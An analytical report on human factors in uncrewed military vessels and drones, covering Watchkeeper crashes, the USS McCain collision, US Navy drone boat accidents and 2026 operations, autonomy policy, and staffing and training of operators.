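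The drone was landing by itself in a crosswind. Its landing system had to sense the ground within a set time. The drone touched the runway, but the system did not register it, so the drone abandoned the landing and began to climb for another attempt. The status display showed an alert about this, along with the altitude and rate of climb, but the crew were watching the video. It showed the drone drifting off the runway, and then grass that seemed to be standing still. Air traffic control had just reported a touchdown.

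The crew concluded that the drone had landed and run onto the grass. One pilot ordered it to abort the landing, which had no effect because it was already aborting automatically. Two seconds later, the pilot cut the engine. The drone fell from about 40 feet, glided across a road and hit a tree. Lynch and colleagues give the gap between the automatic and manual aborts as four seconds in one place and two in another. By either count, the crew had only about six seconds to realise that the system had not sensed the ground.

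This was a mode error, because the pilot's action was sensible for the state he thought the machine was in, but the machine was in a different state. Lynch and colleagues explained it with the perceptual cycle model, which the psychologist Ulric Neisser published in 1976. In this model, past experience gives a person a mental template, or schema, for what is happening. The schema directs what the person looks at and does, and the new information this brings in confirms or changes the schema. Working with four experts who had 18 to 40 years of experience, the researchers sorted the events in the accident report into information from the world, schemas and actions, and arranged them in order.

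The crew's mistaken belief persisted for several reasons. Drones had drifted on landing at that airport before, so the drift looked normal. A touchdown call usually meant that the drone had landed. The crew also knew from landing trials that a Watchkeeper lost speed much faster on grass and that they would need to cut the engine quickly. The camera faced backwards, which protected its lens during landing but gave them only a partial view. One pilot at first reported the drift in the wrong direction.

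Lynch and colleagues then drew a second cycle showing what should have happened. The important difference is that the crew would have checked the status display for the words "ground contact" and found the abort alert instead. But the alert did not stand out visually and made no sound, and the crew had never practised anything like this. The simulator could not combine a failure to sense the ground, a drone leaving the runway and a video picture. It offered about 71 emergencies, while the real system had 760 possible failures and alerts.

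The ground station was also crowded, with five people instead of the usual three, because the flight was part of a captaincy course. The spare pilot, sitting behind the others, said "engine cut", and the pilots could not tell who had spoken. The instructor had asked the first pilot to lead, so it was unclear whether that pilot needed the instructor's agreement before cutting the engine. The crew was not quite sure who was in command, much as the McCain's crew did not know which station had control.

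### Design advice for uncrewed ships

For uncrewed ships, Lynch and colleagues recommend prominent alerts with sound, clear roles in the control room, and simulators that cover more abnormal situations. They also want designers to consider when a video feed helps and when it distracts, and suggest that the Watchkeeper's feed might be better switched off during landing. A ship's crew would usually have more than six seconds, which limits the comparison, but a large ship is slow to turn or stop, so its crew must also decide earlier.

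Switching off the video would be a mistake for many USVs. In SSC Pacific's simulator, some hazards appeared only on camera. It might be better to show the vehicle's mode on the video, so that an operator staring at grass or water also sees the word "climbing" or "turning".

Another recommendation is to brief operators on how a vessel has behaved in a particular place. This could backfire, because knowing that drones often drifted at West Wales helped the crew accept the drift as normal. The briefing would also have to include a limit for acceptable drift.

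An earlier Watchkeeper crash, in 2014, shows that crews should not always believe the status display. FlightGlobal's *Crashed Watchkeeper thought it had landed* reports that turbulence led the computer to register a touchdown while the aircraft was still in the air. The computer pushed the nose down, as it would after landing, and the aircraft dived into the ground. The display showed that the aircraft had landed, and the crew learned of the crash from a call on the control tower's radio frequency.

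In 2014 the status message was wrong, and in 2018 the crew missed a correct one. Training that fixed one of these problems could cause the other. USV operators would do better with two independent signs of what the boat is doing, such as its reported mode and its measured speed, and an alert when the two disagree.

The analysis has some weaknesses. It relies on an official report that the Ministry of Defence (2019) redacted to protect relations with allies and a contractor's technical details. Three of the five researchers worked for Thales, which made the Watchkeeper and helped pay for the study. They are frank about the poor alert, but they focus on the crew's decisions and say little about why the landing system missed the runway. The organisational causes may also have been serious. Janes reported that, after two other Watchkeeper crashes in 2017, a former head of the Defence Safety Authority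 criticised both Thales and the ministry for not fully understanding how the aircraft worked and for making it too complex to fly.

### Drone boats in US Navy tests

Much less is public about accidents with naval drone boats. Reuters reported in August 2025 that two drone boats, built by Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, had collided during a US Navy test off California the previous month. One boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software problem, the other hit its side, rode up over the deck and landed back in the water. In another test a few weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat that was pulling it. The support boat's captain ended up in the water but survived.

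A source told Reuters that both accidents combined software failures with human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and separate autonomy software. If this is right, the operators faced a version of the McCain's problem, confusion over who was in control, with the added possibility that the two software systems held conflicting information about which of them was in control. A display showing only "autonomous" would not help an operator to work out which one was.

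These accounts are not detailed enough for a reconstruction like the one investigators made for the McCain. An investigation would need to establish whether the second boat detected the stalled one, what its operator's screen showed, who could stop it and how long they had. For the towing accident, investigators would need to know whether the boat was still accepting commands and whether the people on the support boat knew. Without these details, nobody outside the Navy and the companies can say how much software faults and human error each contributed to either accident. The runaway USV from USS Tulsa is equally hard to assess.

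Even without a full report, one lesson from the collision is that when one boat in a group stops, the other boats or their operators need to be alerted at once.

Full reports on such accidents may stay rare. The ministry withheld parts of the WK050 report because publishing them would harm a supplier's business, and companies competing to sell drone boats could make the same argument. A navy could still publish the sequence of commands, alerts and responses, which would help other operators and reveal little about how the software works.

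### "Human error" as a cause

Investigators often sort causes into software faults, operator errors and organisational failures, but one accident can fit all three. The 2014 Watchkeeper crash is the closest of these cases to a pure software fault. Nothing malfunctioned on the McCain, so a simple classification would label the collision an operator error. The Maritime Executive's *USS McCain* (2017) attributed it in large part to "a simple human error", confusion over who had the helm.

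The NTSB gave the probable cause as a lack of effective oversight by the US Navy, which led to poor training and inadequate procedures. It also found that the touchscreen design had made the sailors' errors more likely. The Navy blamed many of the decisions on the captain's poor judgement, but said that no single person was fully responsible. The investigators largely agreed about what happened, but the NTSB traced the cause further back.

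The cause an investigation names affects what a navy does next. If it blames a careless sailor, the remedy is discipline or more training. The Navy prosecuted the captain and the chief petty officer, and both pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. But punishment does not change the small green text, and a control system that hides who is steering can cause the same thing to happen to a well-trained sailor on any of the other ships that have it. People should still answer for real negligence, and the crew did make mistakes that better-prepared sailors might have avoided.

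Accident statistics can count human errors without explaining them. Lynch and colleagues cite a review of 68 US military drone accidents between 2011 and 2014, in which 38% of the causal factors were unsafe acts. Of those acts, 53% were errors of judgement or decision, or about a fifth of all causal factors. These figures don't show how many of the decisions looked reasonable given what was on the operator's screen. Lynch and colleagues argue that an investigator who finds a human error should then ask why it happened.

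### Hindsight and the accidents that never happened

Once people know the outcome of an accident, they tend to see the decisions that led to it as obvious mistakes. The McCain's captain ordered one sailor to steer and another to control speed, and that order triggered the collision. The Navy later instructed every destroyer captain with the same system to divide the work this way. The order was good practice, but he should have given it earlier because, as the NTSB rightly found, transferring controls close to other ships added risk.

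Singapore's investigators used a substitution test, a useful check on hindsight. They put another person in the role of the tanker's master in a simulator. He also slowed down rather than turning, but he ordered full power astern, while the real master had only reduced to half ahead. The test is weak evidence because it had only one participant. A navy could run it with 20 operators who had not heard of the accident. If 15 of them made the same mistake, the design would be a better explanation for it than the individual.

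Even a thorough investigation may not establish what an operator intended, because logs record what the system did and the only evidence of intent may be the person's memory weeks later. Three sailors on the McCain denied touching anything that would have moved its steering. The logs showed no malfunction, and the Navy concluded that somebody must have moved it. The NTSB thought the lee helm had probably taken control.

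The largest gap in accident investigations is the accidents that people prevented. Destroyer crews had worked around problems with this navigation system for years before the McCain's 2017 collision. According to Miller and colleagues, technicians sometimes disabled the touchscreen so that an accidental tap could not move the rudder. One component could fail when tracking more than 150 ships, so sailors deleted some before the total got that high. The McCain's crew usually dealt with faults by restarting the system. The Navy's database of problems with major ship systems contained no report mentioning the navigation system until 2018.

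Accident reports leave out the software mistakes that operators catch. If a USV's software makes 1,000 dangerous mistakes and its operators catch 990, investigators will write ten reports, each about a mistake that an operator missed. Someone reading only those reports might conclude that the operators were the weak point and remove them, which would turn ten accidents into as many as 1,000. Laboratory experiments on failure detection can count both catches and misses, but only under artificial conditions. To get the same count at sea, a navy would have to log every operator override and check a sample to see what the USV would have done otherwise.

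## Combat use, staffing and training

Armed forces mostly publicise successful missions, unlike accident investigators, who study failures. Ukraine has attacked Russian ships with USVs since 2022, and in 2026 the US Navy used its own in a rescue, a strike and a deployment with an aircraft carrier. Public accounts describe the boats and targets in much more detail than the people who steered and supervised the boats and authorised the attacks.

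### Ukraine's pilots

Ukraine's military intelligence service operates Magura boats, and its security service, the SBU, operates Sea Baby boats. Pilots ashore steer both types over a satellite link, using video from the boat.

A boat travelling at 20 knots would take about eight hours to cover the 160 nautical miles from Odesa to Sevastopol, Russia's main naval base in Crimea. The pilot may have little to do for most of that time, but then has to find a ship, often in the dark, and steer into it while its crew fires at the boat. Experiments rarely combine such a long wait with such a sudden demand. In the Norwegian study of simulated ferries, the longest quiet period was 30 minutes.

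Ukrainian video of the sinking of the Russian missile corvette Ivanovets in February 2024 shows several boats hitting the ship one after another. Somebody presumably decided the order and kept the boats out of each other's way. The video doesn't show how many people this took, because a boat looks the same on screen whether one pilot or a team of four operates it.

Jamming is hardest to deal with near the target. A boat that loses its link during the crossing can continue along its route and wait for the signal to return, but if the link fails in the last minute, the attack probably fails too unless software can finish it. Designers therefore have a reason to automate the final approach, which is also when a pilot could still notice that the target is the wrong ship.

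Even exact crew sizes from Ukraine would be a poor guide for other navies. A boat that explodes on its target doesn't have to be recovered, refuelled or repaired, so a navy that plans to reuse its boats needs more people for each one.

### A rescue off Oman

The US Navy's best-known small USV of 2026 is the Corsair, a 24-foot diesel boat made by Saronic. Task Force 59, the US Fifth Fleet's unit for uncrewed systems and artificial intelligence, began using it in the Middle East in late March. In the early hours of 9 June local time, an American Apache helicopter came down in the sea off Oman with two soldiers aboard.

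Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, chose a Corsair because it was nearby and could do the job, according to MarineLink's *US Navy Drone Rescues Apache Helicopter Crew* (2026). The boat found the soldiers, they climbed aboard, and it took them to another spot on the water, where a helicopter hoisted them up. ABC7 Los Angeles' *What to know about the unmanned drone boat* (2026) reports that the rescue took about two hours.

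Military officials told American media that an operator piloted the Corsair remotely, according to AFP's *Drone rescue highlights US Navy's autonomous push*. Kantor (2026), in *How A High-Tech Boat Rescued Downed US Troops Overseas*, describes the boat as powered by artificial intelligence, which could suggest that it carried out the rescue by itself. Both descriptions could be partly right if software handled the transit and a person took over near the soldiers. It is also unclear how the soldiers were found. Software could have detected them, the operator could have seen them on camera, or their radios could have given their position.

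The soldiers climbed aboard the Corsair themselves, which was one of the hardest parts of the rescue. A crew can pull an unconscious person out of the water and give first aid, but an uncrewed Corsair can rescue only people who are able to climb aboard. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told AFP that these boats are for surveillance and not necessarily equipped for search and rescue. The mission still needed a helicopter crew, although that crew could pick up the soldiers away from the crash site.

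### Three boats against a naval base

On 12 July, three Corsair sea drones hit a submarine and ship maintenance facility at Iran's Bandar Abbas naval base. This was the first time American forces had used sea drones in combat, according to a Central Command statement quoted in *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US* (Barrett, 2026). The statement credits Central Command's forces without specifying who steered the boats, how many people supervised them or who approved the attack.

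The released video lasts 25 seconds and combines footage from an uncrewed aircraft with footage from one Corsair's own camera, according to *U.S. Employs Armed Surface Drones In Combat For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026). Because that boat exploded, it must have transmitted its footage by radio beforehand, so its link could carry video during at least part of the final approach. Someone could therefore have been watching, but a video link doesn't prove that anyone could steer or stop the boat. The aircraft also needed someone to operate or supervise it, so the operation involved more people than those assigned to the boats.

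D'Urso describes the boats as "independently approaching" the base. This could mean that each boat steered itself, or only that they came in separately. The description fits both three pilots with one boat each and one supervisor watching all three, so the strike isn't evidence that one person can control three boats.

Stopping an attack at the last moment would be difficult for any supervisor. Civilians monitoring three vessels at MARIN took 25 seconds on average to react, and in that time a Corsair at its top speed of 35 knots would cover 450 metres. If a fishing boat drifted into the harbour entrance, the supervisor would have to notice it, decide what to do and get a command through quickly.

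The strike also differed from the work this part of the Navy had been doing. Unmanned Task Group 59.1, which the Navy set up under Task Force 59 in January 2024, had launched USVs from Aqaba in Jordan to watch the "pattern of life" in the Red Sea. A surveillance operator who mistakes a fishing boat for a smuggler sends a ship on a wasted trip, but the same mistake in an attack could kill the people aboard. Skilled surveillance operators therefore need further training before they take part in strikes, even if they use the same boat and screen.

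### What US policy leaves to people

The main American policy on these decisions is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Its January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon may have amended it since then.

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets by itself once it is activated, and it still counts as autonomous if an operator can stop it. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the forces receive them, with exceptions for some defensive systems.

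People still decide to use the weapon in both cases. Whoever authorises, directs or operates it must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, which set out when a force may attack. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status, and switch its functions on and off. But the directive doesn't require a person to steer or to approve each attack separately.

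If planners selected the facility at Bandar Abbas before launch, the Corsairs could have steered themselves the whole way and still counted as semi-autonomous. A cruise missile works in a similar way. The comparison is reasonable for a fixed target like a building, but a boat is much slower than a missile. From 100 nautical miles away, a Corsair would take almost three hours at full speed, while a missile flying at 500 knots would take 12 minutes. Civilians could enter the area in those three hours, so someone needs to check later that the approval given at launch still holds.

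Keeping a person in the decision does not guarantee a good decision. In the Western Australian experiments, students who had to approve or reject each recommendation accepted more than a quarter of the wrong ones. A commander with more training, better intelligence and more time should do better, but a policy that requires human judgement can't ensure that the display gives the person enough information to exercise that judgement.

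### An uncrewed ship in a carrier group

A medium USV sailed with the aircraft carrier Theodore Roosevelt and its escorts on 8 October 2026. Medium USVs had already crossed the Pacific, but none had deployed with a carrier strike group. The acting Navy secretary, Hung Cao, announced the deployment. Navy spokespeople did not identify the vessel when Vincent asked (*US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group*, 2026).

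The first unmanned vessel to deploy with a carrier strike group was probably Seahawk. The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* (2026) notes that the Navy had released pictures in September of the destroyer USS Chafee practising refuelling Seahawk from astern. Refuelling at sea usually takes a deck crew on each ship. If one ship has nobody aboard, either a machine has to take and connect the hose, or people have to cross over to do it. The destroyer's sailors also have to look after an extra ship.

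When Leidos, which built Seahawk, delivered the vessel in 2021, a company executive described machinery designed to run "for months at a time without maintenance or a crew". A carrier group is a demanding place to test that design, because a breakdown could force the group to leave the vessel behind or assign it an escort.

Cao told an Army conference to "imagine having more guns out there", but Seahawk was unarmed when the Navy received it. The Navy has not released details of how it equipped the vessel for this deployment. If the vessel carries weapons, somebody on another ship needs the authority to fire them and a connection that an opponent can't easily jam.

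The table summarises what military statements and press reports say about people's roles in the three American operations.

| | Helicopter crew rescue | Bandar Abbas strike | Carrier group deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date in 2026 | 9 June | 12 July | From 8 October |
| USVs | One Corsair | Three Corsairs | One medium USV, probably Seahawk |
| Who steered | A remote operator | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
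| Who supervised | Task Force 59, individual roles undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Who authorised force | No force reported | Central Command's forces carried out the strike, individual authority undisclosed | No force reported |

The Navy has good reasons to keep some of these details secret, such as the number of boats each person supervises. But it could publish more about the rescue, including how the operator found the soldiers and how long the final approach took, without helping an enemy much.

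### Sailors who specialise in robotics

In February 2024, the Navy created a career field for enlisted sailors, the robotics warfare specialist. The first group would be "small and selective" (Correll, 2024, *Navy introduces new robotics warfare rating*). The first specialist was a master chief petty officer, the highest enlisted grade (Correll, 2024, *Meet the Navy's first robotics warfare specialist*). Starting with senior people makes sense before the training courses have been written, but a career field also needs many junior sailors to stand watches.

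Three months later, the Navy opened Unmanned Surface Vessel Squadron 3 in San Diego. *Meet the Navy's newest sea drone squadron* (Ziezulewicz, 2024) reports that robotics specialists would both operate and maintain its 16-foot boats. The squadron's commander also expected the operators to draft doctrine, the official guidance on how to use the boats.

Combining the operator and mechanic jobs has advantages. An operator who has replaced a boat's cooling pump will probably understand a temperature alarm better than one who has only seen the boat on a screen. Repair work could also preserve some of the feel for a vessel that Bell fears remote operators will lose. But a sailor can't repair one boat while supervising another, so a squadron that counts each specialist as both a full-time operator and a full-time mechanic will run short of people when it is busiest.

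A separate centre, the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Warfighting Development Center, opened at Little Creek, Virginia, on 24 September 2026. *Navy creates warfighting development center in Virginia* (Harper, 2026) lists its three main jobs as developing ways to fight with uncrewed systems, training sailors, and fielding and testing new technology. The tests are supposed to include realistic threats and poor or absent communications, which would give operators practice in the conditions where they are most likely to lose track of a vehicle.

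The centre will also develop the instruction the Navy needs before it can certify and deploy these systems, according to Seapower Magazine's *U.S. Navy Establishes Robotic and Autonomous Systems Warfighting Development Center* (2026). Its commander, Rear Admiral Melvin Smith, called the opening "just day one". He still had to work out what command structure and resources the centre needed.

Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the US Navy, wants knowledge of these systems to spread well beyond the robotics specialists. He is probably right for the fleet as a whole. A destroyer that refuels a USV, or a ship that sails beside one, needs people aboard who know what the USV will do if it loses its link. But basic familiarity isn't enough to supervise several boats, and sailors who supervise them only occasionally will forget much of what they learned. The Navy may need to teach many sailors the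 basics and train a smaller group in depth.

### Staffing 30 more ships

On 29 September, five days after the centre opened, the Navy announced contracts for 30 medium USVs. Three companies will build ten each, according to *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships* (Trevithick, 2026). *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs* (Ceder, 2026) puts the cost at about $40 million per vessel, or about $1.2 billion altogether.

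Buying from three builders protects the Navy if one design fails, but it could also mean three sets of controls, alarms and spare parts, tripling what an operator has to learn. Unfamiliar controls had already caused trouble on the McCain and for the civilians who piloted small UUVs and drones. The Navy could reduce this problem by requiring the same operator display for all three designs.

The number of supervisors needed depends on how many vessels are at sea and how many each supervisor can handle. The next table assumes round-the-clock cover and a 40-hour working week, as does the estimate for MUNIN's control centre.

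| Vessels per supervisor | People needed with 10 vessels at sea | People needed with all 30 at sea |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 126 |
| 3 | 17 | 42 |
| 6 | 9 | 21 |

Deployed sailors usually work more than 40 hours a week, so the Navy could manage with fewer of them, but they would be more fatigued. The figures also cover only supervision of the vessels themselves. A USV that hunts submarines needs someone to interpret its sonar, and one that carries missiles needs someone with the authority to fire them.

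With ten vessels at sea, having each supervisor oversee six vessels instead of one would save 33 people. If each of the 30 vessels needed just three full-time maintainers, maintenance would require 90 people. The Navy might therefore save more people by making engines easier to repair than by giving each supervisor more vessels, although developers advertise savings in supervisors much more often.

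### Has the Navy answered CNA's criticism?

In October 2021, CNA, a non-profit organisation that runs the Navy's federally funded research centre, published *Addressing AI's Operational Challenges*, a review of six Navy and Marine Corps strategy and planning documents. The review found that the documents paid too little attention to recruiting, training and assigning the people who would work with the machines.

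The Navy's *Unmanned Campaign Framework* called for recruiting and educating talent, but it listed networks, control systems and data among the things that make uncrewed systems work and left out people. A memorandum on Project Overmatch, the Navy's programme to connect its forces, directed the office responsible for warfare systems to produce "a novel force" but gave the personnel office no similar instruction. CNA concluded that people were the missing element in the strategy.

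CNA posed three broad questions, which are a fair test of what the Navy has done since.

| CNA's question | Evidence by late 2026 | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| How will the work change? | Operators in a dedicated squadron draft doctrine, and a new centre collects lessons from operations | Substantial |
| Can the Navy turn these changes into staffing requirements? | The centre is still working out its own resource needs | Little visible |
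| Can it supply the right people in time? | A robotics career field since 2024, starting with a small group | Partial |

The Navy has made the most progress in creating organisations. It had no robotics career field in 2021 but now has one, along with a centre whose duties include training. Its leaders also describe the problem differently. Caudle wrote that "a prototype is not combat power" (Ceder, 2026, *US Navy stands up hub to prepare unmanned systems for combat*). He added that combat power requires a trained sailor and a reliable system, supported by maintenance, logistics and clear authority, among other things. His list is close to the one that CNA had found incomplete, with the sailor added.

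The second question is harder to answer from public information. CNA wanted system designers and personnel managers to analyse tasks and workload together, so that the Navy would know how many people a new vessel needs and with what skills. The Navy may have done this for the 30 vessels without publishing it, but past practice is not reassuring. A 2003 GAO study cited by CNA found that programme managers could largely decide when to consider crew needs, which hindered efforts to reduce crews through technology.

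CNA also recommended a team to coordinate the offices that fund people and equipment. The Navy has instead linked the new centre to an office that buys uncrewed systems, so that lessons from operations reach developers quickly. This could fix bad displays and unreliable engines, but it would do less about a shortage of trained sailors unless the personnel office is also involved.

CNA also predicts that junior personnel might take on work that officers do now, because they could develop tactics in a simulator without risking an expensive aircraft. The operators who draft doctrine in San Diego are an early example, and a lieutenant, a fairly junior officer, commanded Task Group 59.1 when the Navy set it up. Giving junior people this work makes sense if they know the boats best, but that doesn't mean they should also decide on attacks.

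CNA stood to gain from its recommendations, since it proposed more research and offered to help carry it out. Its criticism may still be right, and the Navy's later decisions suggest that the Navy saw some of the same gaps. The number of new organisations would be a weaker test than the number of qualified sailors for each vessel at sea, how many of their posts are vacant, and how long their watches last.

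### Does autonomy save people or move them?

A USV may bring savings because it needs no bunks, galley, drinking water or medic. Supervisors ashore can go home after a shift, and one technician in port can serve several vessels. According to AFP, Saronic says its Corsair can stay at sea for more than 50 days and avoids the "cost, risk or fatigue associated with crewed operations".

Small USVs can also help a navy make better use of its existing crews. The Fifth Fleet didn't have enough crewed ships to watch Middle Eastern waters continuously, according to Navy officials cited by ABC7 Los Angeles. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, its commander in 2022, argued that cheap USVs would let it use those ships more efficiently. A market research firm put the price of a Corsair at about $1.2 million, so a navy can afford to station one where nothing may happen for weeks.

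However, Cooper was describing more surveillance with the same crews, rather than the same work with fewer people. Ten boats that each stay out for 50 days produce 12,000 hours of observations. If software discarded 98% of them, analysts would still have 240 hours to review, or six weeks of work for one person. This work is new, because nobody was watching that water before the boats arrived.

CNA found that the US Air Force's uncrewed aircraft similarly did not reduce the total human work for their missions. They removed pilots from the cockpit but created more work in maintenance and intelligence. The comparison isn't exact, because a pilot usually flies the aircraft remotely, while a medium USV can cross an ocean mostly by itself. The extra intelligence work should still carry over, since people also have to interpret sensor data collected at sea.

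A USV is more likely to save personnel when it replaces a ship with a large crew. Suppose 30 crewed vessels would each need 15 people, or 450 in all. If 17 supervisors could cover the uncrewed versions, the navy would need fewer people overall as long as each vessel required no more than 14 for maintenance, analysis and all other work. That looks achievable for a reliable ship. But a crewed boat the size of a Corsair might carry only two or three people, so a Corsair's supporting team could easily be larger than the crew it replaced.

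Moving people away from danger can be worthwhile even if it doesn't reduce the number of staff needed. Cao credited UUVs with making it possible to clear mines from the Strait of Hormuz under threat, and The Maritime Executive adds that this kept the crews of minehunting ships away from Iranian attack. But the American commander also credited navy divers, so some people still worked in the water.

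Where the Navy puts its supervisors also affects how many it needs. The Marine colonel Altman interviewed wants drone boats of his own, and other commanders may want the same. Five units that each keep one supervisor on duty around the clock need about 21 people, while a single control centre covering the same boats with three supervisors at a time needs about 13. But the centre depends on long-distance links, and a unit with its own operators nearby has a better chance of keeping its boats running when an enemy jams the satellites.
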